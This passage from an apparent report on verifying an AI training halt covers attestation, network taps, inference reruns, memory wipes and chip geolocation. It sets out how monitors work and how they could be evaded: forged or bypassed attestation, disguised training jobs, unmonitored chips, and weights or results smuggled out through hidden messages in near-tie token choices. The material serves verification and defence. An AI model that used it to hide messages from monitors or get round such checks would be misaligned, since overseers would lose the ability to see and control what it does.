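For a fixed service, a verifier could close much of the gap with existing tools. The verifier would approve one inference program, which hashes the weights of any model it loads and stops unless the hash is on the approved-model list. The processor's report would show that the virtual machine started with this program, and the program's code would show what it could load. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source tool that issues a limited version of such certificates. They also cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organization that builds privacy tools. But the verifier would have to approve every change to the program. A developer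 that updates its serving software every week would need new approval every week, and safety researchers who write new code each day could hardly work this way.

### Certificates for every job

Baker and colleagues outline a more general scheme. The verifier approves the system software that sits between the jobs and the hardware, rather than each program, and secure boot ensures that the chips start only with that software. The system software examines every job and produces a signed certificate of what ran. Nobody has built the whole scheme, so the following example shows how it is supposed to work.

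A developer has 1,024 accelerators and must stop training during June, but may go on serving an approved model, X. It serves X on 512 of them all month. When the engineers start the job, they declare that it is inference and identify the parts of memory that will hold the weights and the customers' requests. The system software hashes the weights and finds the hash on the approved list. It then checks that the job behaves as declared, exchanging no gradients and leaving the weights unchanged.

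When the job ends, the system software creates a certificate containing the job's type, the hash of model X, hashes of the requests and answers, and the chip-hours used. The chips sign it and add one to a counter in protected storage. The verifier checks the signatures and enters 512 × 720 = 368,640 chip-hours in the account as inference on model X.

The developer reports the other 512 accelerators as idle, but its researchers use them for ten days to train a new model, which takes 122,880 chip-hours. They could try to hide the run in several ways.

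If a developer declares a training run as inference, the system software should detect the changing weights and the exchange of gradients. Baker and colleagues propose that the software either check the declaration itself or sign a log that the verifier later tests on a computer both sides trust.

If the researchers declare the run honestly and then delete the certificate, the chip's counter will reveal the gap. Suppose the verifier's latest certificate from a chip is number 40. The verifier asks the chip for its current count, again with a random number so that the researchers can't reuse an old answer, and gets 41. The developer then has to explain what job 41 was. The chip could also store the certificates, or the verifier could look for the missing hours in the chip-hour account.

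The researchers' best option may be to restart the chips with ordinary software that creates no certificates. The counter would stay at 40, and every certificate the verifier held would be genuine. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the approved software was present all month. Baker and colleagues list several possibilities. A firmware update could remove the option to turn secure boot off, though chip makers have tried this before and left exploitable flaws. A hardware counter could advance whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. The verifier could query the chips at random times, or give each one a password at startup that the system software keeps only in memory. A chip that can still return the password hasn't restarted. A rack's electricity meter would also help.

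When the developer has written the code to mislead, checking whether a job matches its declaration is a harder problem than the counters. Baker and colleagues warn that a job could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary input or output, or generate its training data inside the cluster, so that no incoming file would reveal it. Their list of open research problems includes identifying a job's code, weights and data despite deliberate disguise.

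A developer could also mix chips that run the attestation scheme with chips that don't, and give the forbidden part of the work to the unmonitored chips. To counter this, each chip could block communication with any neighbour that can't present a certificate from the verifier, and the main processor could record which chips took part in each job.

A research agent running on model X would still pass attestation. The hashes of requests and answers would help only if the developer kept the text so that the verifier could have it reviewed.

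### Who has to be honest

The chip maker has the most power to deceive. It creates the factory keys, signs the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference measurements. Nvidia could in principle certify a chip that doesn't exist, or add the hash of altered firmware to the list of acceptable values. Usually the maker also signs the firmware, so it could release an update that produces false reports. For a halt of a few months, the verifier could guard against later changes by copying the reference measurements on the first day and examining any new firmware before accepting it.

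Workload certificates would also require trusting whoever writes the system software. General-purpose operating systems have millions of lines of code, and people regularly find security flaws in them. Baker and colleagues think a hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, would be more manageable, because some open-source ones have only tens of thousands of lines exposed to attack. A security expert they interviewed was confident that such a hypervisor could be made suitable for high-stakes use after extensive auditing.

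Customers of confidential computing don't have to trust the cloud operator with their data. A verifier would still depend on the operator to control who enters the building. If the developer rents its machines, its researchers can't easily tamper with the hardware without help from someone at the cloud company. A developer that owns its data center already controls physical access to the hardware.

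These demands may be acceptable for a government checking a domestic developer that uses Nvidia chips. As with the cloud provider's bills, the developer would need a second company's help to forge a record. Nvidia wants to keep a large customer happy, but it would risk much more than that customer's orders by forging certificates. The government can also examine how Nvidia generates and stores keys.

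Google would be a harder case, because it both designs the TPUs and owns the clusters. If Google also controls the signing keys for TPU firmware, an attestation from a TPU during a halt at DeepMind would be Google's own record, signed by Google. The verifier would at least need to inspect how Google handles the keys, and might want to install its own software on the chips.

American officials would have little reason to trust a report signed by a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials might suspect that Nvidia had built a backdoor into its chips for the US government. Baker and colleagues describe what it would take to establish trust. Inspectors would choose chips at random, strip them layer by layer, and scan each layer with an electron microscope. They would compare the scans with the declared design and search that design for backdoors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process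 destroys it. The two sides would also have to take firmware-signing authority away from the chip's designer and produce the reference measurements together. They would need to check the chip's declared speed too, since a false figure would distort the chip-hour account.

If existing chips had flaws that nobody could repair, the parties would need new ones. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They don't rule out that existing chips are secure enough, but they expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have design flaws that let a state get around them.

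### The security record

Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features up to mid-2025 mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high certification. Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX have all had secure boot failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. Some products have improved. It was once common to break into fully updated iPhones by publicly known methods, but those methods no longer work.

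AI chips don't seem to have had much outside security testing. The security experts Baker and colleagues interviewed said that companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their hardware, and Nvidia had no program for paying people who report flaws. Several wanted a separate part of the chip to handle only security, because a simple component is easier to protect. But one of them said researchers had broken such components whenever they got hold of one.

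Physical access is the most serious weakness of attestation for verifying a halt. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia's confidential computing resists basic physical attacks, such as recording the traffic between processor and accelerator, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from its scope. Gu and colleagues report that the design's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package, which is assumed to be highly impractical.

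In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest confidential computing features of Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment, they recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with those keys could sign false reports, and the researchers showed that this also undermined confidential computing on Nvidia accelerators connected to such a server. Other academic groups had published physical attacks on older Intel and AMD products a few weeks earlier. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to resist such attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix.

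That answer makes some sense for a cloud customer, who mainly worries about hackers and curious administrators, but much less for a halt, where the suspect may own the server and can spend months attacking it in private. The verifier would have to add the protections the makers leave out, using seals on the servers, cameras and unannounced inspections.

A verifier has an advantage over a cloud customer because it can keep an inventory of the chips. The customer usually doesn't know which machine it is using, so a criminal with the keys from one compromised server can impersonate many others. The verifier expects one report from each listed chip. If it has recorded the identity of every processor and accelerator, a report copied from another machine will either appear twice or leave that machine without one. To hide a run on 512 accelerators in eight-chip servers, the developer would probably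 have to tamper with all 64 servers, and the technicians who did the work would know. That makes it more likely that someone will report the tampering, though it doesn't make the attestation secure.

### If someone can forge the signatures

All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one. Each H100 signs with an elliptic-curve key. Its private key is a large number $d$ and its public key is

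$$Q = dG,$$

where $G$ is a fixed point on a curve and $dG$ means adding $G$ to itself $d$ times. Computing $Q$ is easy, but there is no publicly known practical way to get back from $Q$ to $d$. RSA, the other common signature method, relies instead on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, and new mathematics might make them easier for ordinary computers.

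On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement on this risk with the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat. At the time there was an unconfirmed rumour that AI had broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys. One security executive thought it had prompted the NSA's advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Experts quoted by the Associated Press, in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, said the announcements did not mean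 that current encryption was broken, though Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that he had been briefed on something he called "a big deal".

A break in RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would be worse for attestation than a physical attack, because the forger wouldn't need physical access to a server. Someone who derived one chip's private key could sign false reports as that chip. With the key behind Nvidia's root certificate, they could certify chips that don't exist, and with a firmware-signing key, they could sign altered firmware so that it passes secure boot.

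Replacing the signature method on an existing chip is difficult because its identity key sits in fuses and its first startup program in permanent memory. In a separate advisory the same day, the NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's life, so buyers who neglect this now may have to replace hardware later (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). The advisory covers national security systems. Under existing policy, new commercial products for those systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027 (ExecutiveGov, *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*), and older ones that can't will be phased out by 2030. Commercial AI clusters have no such deadline, though the agencies are bringing chip designers into the wider effort.

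The NSA's recommended replacement for signatures, ML-DSA-87, relies on a different mathematical problem involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In the same week, Anthropic published mathematical results that raise theoretical questions about this family of methods. An independent panel of cryptographers judged that the attack in those results falls far short of breaking the current standards, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, and the NSA kept its recommendation.

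Users of attestation ordinarily worry that a foreign intelligence service or a criminal will break the signatures, but during a halt the verifier would have to worry about the developer, since AI companies are making these discoveries. A company that had found a practical attack and kept it secret could forge its own compliance reports. On the public evidence this is a remote possibility, and probably a poor reason to reject attestation for a halt of a few months. A verifier could still require a second signature from a separate device that uses a post-quantum method, so that a forger would have to defeat both. It could also store a dated hash of every report when it arrives. Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than RSA or elliptic curves, so if someone learned to forge the signatures in 2030, the verifier could still show which reports it had received during the halt.

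## Recording traffic and rerunning a sample of jobs

Attestation depends on secrets inside a chip that the suspect may own. A cluster has to exchange data with the outside world, however, and a verifier can record that traffic with its own equipment. Without relying on the accelerator's reports about itself, the verifier can then rerun a random sample of the recorded jobs to see whether they give the same output.

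Cankaya's MIRI working paper gives the most detailed version of this approach. Cankaya assumes the United States and China would each try to hack the other's equipment, so some of his precautions would be excessive for a domestic halt. He wants a system that can be added to existing clusters within weeks or months and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%. Nobody has built the full design.

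### Tapping the links

Servers in an AI data center usually connect to several networks. The frontend network carries customers' requests, the answers, file loads and engineers' logins. A much faster network carries the data that accelerators exchange while working together on one model, and another connects them to storage. Cankaya would draw a boundary around a pod, a group of a few hundred accelerators that can serve a model on its own, and let only frontend links cross it. The heaviest traffic would then stay inside the pod, and the traffic left to record would be easier to interpret because it contains the text going in and out.

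The verifier fits a network tap to each of these links. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. The copied light goes to a small device that cuts the traffic into chunks, hashes each chunk and sends the hashes to the verifier. The device has fixed circuits instead of software and never interprets the content, so an attacker has few ways to compromise it. As with the scheduler log, the hashes are commitments, and the developer keeps the traffic.

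A developer might worry that the verifier's device could leak secrets, so Cankaya splits the outgoing fibre as well. The developer gets a copy of everything the device sends and recomputes the hashes, so it would notice anything extra. A relay owned by the developer also converts the light into electrical signals and back, which removes any message hidden in the light's brightness or colour. The device doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry a message. Instead, each side notes when the hashes arrive.

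Stock exchanges and telephone companies already tap their networks. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic for its regulators. But those companies trust their own taps. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic the way his design requires. The design also includes a device that standardizes packet headers and timing, because a developer could hide messages in them. Researchers at Rice University built such a device from a programmable switch, but nobody has made a version in fixed circuits.

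It's also unclear how much of the traffic a verifier could explain. Ideally it would account for every byte leaving the pod, because an unexplained byte could be part of a smuggled result. But logins and monitoring data are hard to reproduce, and the operating system may split the same answer into packets differently each time. The developer can store the raw traffic or install networking software that always splits an answer the same way. Cankaya doesn't know what mixture of traffic crosses these links, and his cost estimate assumes the total is at most about a hundred times the customer traffic.

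### One request, from the customer to the verdict

Suppose that on 10 June a customer asks an approved model, X, to summarise a contract. The request and the answer enter and leave the pod mixed in with other traffic. The tap hashes the whole stream, and the verifier stores the hashes. The developer stores the traffic and adds an entry to a manifest, a running list of what traffic each range of hashes covers. The entry might read "hashes 5,001 to 5,040: answer to request 812, model X", which is a claim the verifier has not yet checked.

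In July the verifier draws a random sample of hashes that includes this stretch. The audit takes place in an isolated room inside the developer's data center, so the confidential data never leaves the building.

1. The verifier sends its selection into the room over a link that can carry data in only one direction.
2. The developer supplies the stored traffic, the manifest entries and the details necessary for a rerun, such as software versions.
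3. Computers in the room hash the traffic, compare the result with the June hashes, and reassemble the packets into the request and the answer.
4. They run model X on the request and compare its output with the recorded answer.
5. A program checks that model X is on the approved-model list and reads the text for forbidden uses.
6. If everything is in order, only the list of checked hashes leaves the room. Otherwise the output also identifies the hashes of the suspicious data.

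The verifier learns that request 812 was what the developer said it was, without seeing the contract, the answer or the model's weights. Nuclear arms control has a precedent in CIVET and TRIS, systems that analyse radiation from a warhead and give inspectors a yes or no without showing them the underlying measurements.

Cankaya would put at least three computer systems in the room, built from separate supply chains, with one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree. Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which nobody can fully vet, so a small, simple device manages them. It gives them the request but withholds the recorded answer, so a tampered accelerator can't just copy that answer and has to do the computation.

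An audit can also end early. If the developer can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different answer, the developer may have lied about the job, or something may have broken. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the room until the parties find out why. Someone could cause disagreements on purpose, leaking one bit each time, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree on how many to tolerate.

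The verifier can re-examine stored records later with better software, so a cheating developer has to guess what that software will look for. But this requires storing customers' data. Baker and colleagues suggested keeping it for only a few days, which would rule out auditing a June request in July. A halt order would have to specify how long to keep the data.

For a domestic halt, one verifier-owned machine in a locked room might be enough, since the developer could sue if officials leaked its secrets. The reading step would be just as important, because a research agent running on model X would pass every other step.

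### Why an honest rerun can disagree

Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 changes nothing. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An accelerator adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it processes together (the batch size).

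The differences are tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same model answered the same question 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

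A verifier can avoid part of the problem by feeding the request and the recorded answer into the model together, rather than generating the answer again. It then checks which token the model would have chosen at each position. One swapped token counts as one mismatch and doesn't make the rest of the answer diverge. This also takes less compute time, because accelerators process existing text three to five times faster than they generate new text, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

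### Measuring the size of a disagreement

Normally the choice of token also includes deliberate randomness. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and the software adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the $g_i$, so a verifier who has the seed can regenerate them. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens then match exactly. For the others, their method, DiFR, measures how far the recorded token $t^*$ fell short of the verifier's choice $\hat t$:

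$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}).$$

A gap of 0.01 between the totals for the verifier's winning token and the recorded token looks like rounding error, but a gap of 4 doesn't. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, limiting the influence of extreme gaps, and compares the average with those from runs it knows to be honest.

Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups ran the model correctly but used different chips or software. Others had a deliberate fault, such as a copy of the model with its weights compressed to four bits each. DiFR identified the compressed copies within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Smaller faults, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision,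 took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

DiFR did worse on Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from a mix of chips. That model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its parts, and rounding errors can change which parts a token uses. In this setting, DiFR's basic version missed both a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a fault that chose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. Both became detectable when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, or gave more weight to rare large gaps. The verifier of a halt can insist on matching hardware, since it knows what hardware the developer owns.

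None of these tests replaced the declared model with a different one. A forbidden successor model should disagree with the approved one far more often than a compressed copy does, so a few hundred tokens would probably expose it. A secretly and lightly fine-tuned copy of the approved model would be harder to detect, and its developer could blame the mismatches on a software change. Honest developers have faults too, such as one that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens for weeks.

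Karvonen and colleagues also tried a more sensitive check, in which the developer saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. This detected four-bit compression from just two tokens. But a developer could write any text, run the model over it and save valid fingerprints. A fingerprint is useful for the chip-hour account because it shows that the model processed the text, but it doesn't show that the model wrote it.

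### Messages hidden in near-ties

If the verifier accepts either token in every near-tie, a server could use near-ties to send hidden messages. It could choose the first of two nearly equally likely tokens to send a 0 and the second to send a 1, and the answer would still read normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied a hacked server that leaks a model's weights this way in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Their defence logs every request, answer and seed, reruns a random subset on an isolated machine, and flags tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it cut the hidden capacity to below 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%.

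They left open how to combine alarms over time, which matters a great deal. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied the rule literally, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. Within 250 answers, the rule had flagged at least 98% of honest streams for every model, but it completely missed the simpler of their two attacks.

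Their alternative accumulates evidence over whole answers. It starts at 1 and changes after each answer $j$ by a factor of

$$E_j = 1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q).$$

$A_j$ is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch too wide to be a close tie, and 0 otherwise. $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and $\lambda_j$ is a weight based only on earlier answers. With $q$ at 5% and $\lambda_j$ at 5, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the evidence score by 5.75, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.75. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 200. In practice, the monitor averages seven of these scores, each with a different definition of "too wide". Honest traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, as long as the requests, model and software stay like those in the calibration.

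| Model | Tokens that differ in an honest rerun | Answers with at least one difference | Answers before the alarm, attacker without the seed (median) | Attacks caught within 250 answers, attacker with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 14 | 0% |

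The last column is for the fastest leak tested with an attacker who has the seed, about 0.03 to 0.05 bits per token. None of these tests produced false alarms on honest traffic. The seed makes such a difference because it lets the attacker tell which ties are close enough to look like rounding. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models and have more honest mismatches for an attacker to hide among.

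These experiments were about protecting a company from a hacked server. In a halt, the developer runs the server and so has the seed, which means the last column applies. At 0.03 bits per token, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take around 260 trillion tokens. A kilobyte, which is enough to report which of two architectures learned faster, would take only about 260,000 tokens, or about 450 average-length answers. Limits on leakage can therefore keep a new model inside the pod, but not the result of an experiment.

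### Reproducing every bit

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the verifier doesn't have to make allowances for near-ties. The order of the additions is almost always fixed on a given set-up, so the verifier can repeat the calculation exactly if it knows the type of chip, the exact weights, how the developer divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

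He ran unmodified versions of two common inference programs on rented Nvidia chips. With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. A few compressed models, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, were exceptions. Their software lets parallel parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish, but a developer could avoid using it.

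The verifier doesn't need the same chips to rerun a job either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia accelerators. In a test on one attention block of Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a text of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chips. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which the program doesn't yet handle, though he found that they need no new kinds of arithmetic. He has tried only Nvidia hardware.

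Exact reruns could also help the verifier notice undeclared work. If a developer slips extra requests into a batch, the rounding errors in the declared answers can change, and the rerun then won't match. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the extra requests had no effect, so a mismatch would show only that they were present. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results, and batch size had no effect when the model was reading texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models use software that gives the same answer at any batch size, which is convenient for engineers but removes this evidence. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software that preserves it.

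Exact reruns would close the near-tie channel, at least for the answers the verifier checks. They would also take fairly little computing power. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 average requests a day on a large model would take about three server processors, and rerunning 32,000 requests a day of 100,000 tokens each would take around 275. Imitating the rounding would multiply both figures by at least ten.

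### How many jobs to check

The arithmetic is the same as for finding missing chips in the inventory. If a fraction $p$ of the developer's records are false, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% | 25.9% |
| 30,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 95.0% |

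The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so as long as the total is much larger than the sample, 3,000 checks are as informative for a billion requests as for a million. Catching one false record can be enough to expose a developer that must stay hidden, as the deterrence argument assumed.

Even a small share of false records can hide many small experiments. If false records account for 0.1% of the computing at a site with 100,000 accelerators, that is 100 accelerators, which supply 72,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. On the earlier estimates, that would cover some 40 to 90 experiments the size of GPT-2's training run, but the same accelerators would take over a year to supply the computing for one typical innovation of 2028. To detect small experiments, the verifier therefore needs many more checks, which it could spread over time. At 3,200 checks a day, it would make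 96,000 in a month, enough to detect a false share of about 0.003% with 95% probability if the cheating lasted all month.

The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If a check works only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks. $p$ is a share of records, which may be very different from a share of computing. Ten million customer requests could be genuine while a single entry for "maintenance, 500 accelerators, one week" is false, and a uniform random draw from the list would almost certainly miss it. The verifier should therefore draw records in proportion to the chip-hours they cover.

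Sampling tests only recorded traffic, so checking more jobs doesn't help detect work that leaves no record. A training job whose data is already inside the pod doesn't need to send anything across the tapped link. Its output could be stored on a disk until the halt is over, or leave by another route. Power lines and radio signals could carry data past the tap, so Cankaya recommends filtering the lines and jamming the signals, and thinks it's realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, 324 megabytes would still get out in a month.

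### Filling and wiping memory

A hidden training job needs memory for its weights, gradients and data. The verifier can take that memory away with the method suggested earlier for idle chips. It fills the memory with random numbers, which no program can compress, and then asks for the numbers at randomly chosen positions. Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before.

The machine also has to answer quickly, because otherwise it could keep the random numbers somewhere else and fetch them on demand. Main memory responds in around 100 nanoseconds, memory in another server in one or two microseconds, and a very fast disk in several microseconds. These differences are measurable in principle, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. The alternative is to disconnect the servers from each other during the test.

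Wiping is slow mainly because of the disks. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey from Amodo, reports initial experiments on H200s and estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems takes about 24 hours. Without the disks, it estimates about 43 minutes for a compute tray, the GB200's version of a server. A full wipe once a month would use about 3.3% of the available chip-hours, and a daily wipe without disks about 3%. A site with 100,000 accelerators would lose 2.4 million chip-hours in each full wipe, though it could wipe one pod at a time to keep serving customers. Removing or locking the disks would be simpler where the pod can work without them.

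Wipes are useful at the start and end of a halt. A wipe at the start clears out hidden datasets and half-trained models, and everything the developer loads afterwards has to pass the tap. A wipe at the end, before the verifier removes the taps, destroys anything the developer trained during the halt. In between, the verifier could keep spare memory full, so that an accelerator serving an approved model has no room for a second one. That would be awkward because the memory needed to serve requests varies with demand. Cankaya treats these measures as an optional addition to the taps and lists leftover capacity in disk chips among the unsolved problems.

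### Why training is harder to check

Inference fits into a pod of a few hundred accelerators, and only text needs to cross the pod's boundary. A large training run has no small boundary, because thousands of accelerators exchange gradients at every step. The verifier can draw the boundary around the whole training cluster, but that leaves far more equipment inside that might be doing something else. Alternatively, it can tap the fast internal networks and record a random sample of the light passing through them, since hashing everything would be very expensive. It is not yet known whether simple glass splitters work on links that fast.

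Rerunning training is also more demanding. The verifier needs the weights from before and after a step and the data for that step, so the developer has to save copies of the weights, which take up terabytes each. If a step takes one second on 10,000 accelerators, a server with eight accelerators would need about 21 minutes at the same efficiency, and it probably couldn't hold the model. It is also less certain that training can be rerun exactly, because Cankaya tested only inference and some common training software adds gradients in an unpredictable order. He says that leading developers already prefer software with a fixed order because it makes training easier to reproduce.

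How much this matters depends on what the order forbids. If it forbids all training, the verifier only has to establish that a pod did the inference it declared and had no capacity left for anything else. If it permits training for repairs or safety research under a cap, someone has to check the permitted runs. In a domestic case, the quickest way is probably to read the training code, rerun a few of the smaller jobs, and question the developer's engineers under oath about the rest.

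### Proofs without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for the isolated room. The developer uses cryptography to prove that it has a secret $w$ for which $C(x, w) = y$, without revealing $w$. Here $C$ is the model's calculation, $x$ the request, $y$ the answer and $w$ the weights and intermediate values. The developer does the extra work and the verifier checks a short proof, so the verifier's equipment never handles the weights.

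Producing the proofs is slow. One early system, ZKML, took about an hour on 128 processor cores for a model with 81 million weights. zkLLM, a system for language models, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-weight Llama model had processed 2,048 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues quote 2,646 seconds per token for another system on a 7-billion-weight model. They consider the whole approach impractical and cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for a preparatory step.

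Cankaya is more hopeful because he would prove only a sample of requests, each in a single pass over the finished text. At 803 seconds a proof, one A100 can make about 108 a day. A developer with 200,000 accelerators could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs daily, enough to rule out a false share above 0.028% with 95% confidence. For a model 100 times larger, he expects each proof to take ten times as much compute, if zkLLM's compute needs keep growing as slowly as they have so far. These estimates leave out the preparatory step, which takes another 986 seconds. If the developer had to repeat that step for every proof, the daily number would fall by more than half.

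The proofs also use whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded fractions, so the proven calculation differs slightly from the one that produced the answer. The verifier would again have to tolerate small mismatches, or the proof would have to reproduce the chip's rounding, which nobody has done for a language model. The usual proof systems also make the model's architecture public, which a developer would want to keep as a trade secret. All of these times are for inference. A proof of a training step would take longer because it would also have to cover the gradients and the weight update.

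### What the pilots have produced

Amodo has gone furthest in testing these ideas on real machines. The wiping times come from its experiments, which Cankaya describes as early work. It has also compared network tap designs by how much light they take from the link, how reliable they are and how much delay they add. It is still working out whether glass splitters can handle the fastest links, and that will determine whether taps could cover the internal networks that training uses.

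The Lucid Computing testbed is the more demanding trial because a team there tries to defeat the checks. No findings seem to be public as of early December 2026, so there is no measured detection rate yet for taps, reruns and memory wipes used together against people trying to evade them.

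## Controls built into the chip

A network tap records what crosses a cable, and the verifier works out afterwards whether the developer broke the rule. A control inside the accelerator could act sooner. It might report the chip's location, switch the chip off when a permit runs out, or make it useless for training. Most such proposals came out of export controls, which aim to keep American chips away from Chinese buyers. A halt is a different problem, because the developer holds its chips legally and the verifier mostly knows where they are.

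### Timing a chip's reply

Location reporting relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the reply takes a time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip can't be more than

$$d \le \frac{v\,(t - t_0)}{2},$$

where $v$ is the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and $t_0$ is the shortest time in which the chip can sign. A reply after 2 milliseconds, half a millisecond of it spent signing, puts the chip within 150 kilometres. Servers in several cities each give a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

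A developer can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't speed the reply up. A relay box next to the server doesn't help, because the question still has to reach the real chip and the reply has to come back. To fake a nearby location, the developer would need to put a copy of the chip's key in a device near the server. They might get the key through the kind of physical attacks used against attestation.

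Cables don't run straight and every router adds delay, so the circles are larger than the actual distances require. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell a chip in Texas from one in Malaysia, but not to tell which of two data centers in the same county holds it. The method also can't show who is using a chip.

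During a halt, the replies would mainly help confirm the inventory. If a developer had moved 2,000 listed accelerators to a partner's site 300 miles away, the replies would probably reveal the move, but they would not reveal a move to a warehouse ten miles away. Silence is harder to interpret, because an accelerator can't reply if it is switched off or if it is running in a cluster that the developer has cut off from the internet. Under a total shutdown, every chip should be silent, so the only useful evidence from this method would be a reply from a rack that was supposed to be off.

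Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already does part of this. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor how their chips perform across several data centers, and confirmed to Reuters that it could identify which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use the tool, so that they can show the identity and location of their chips in government audits.

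Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but it gave no start date or list of chip models. The signed reports the tool relies on reportedly work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The new requirement does not apply to American developers, but a government could order an American developer to install the same software. For chips of those two generations, that would be among the quicker measures available.

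### A tracking law for exported chips

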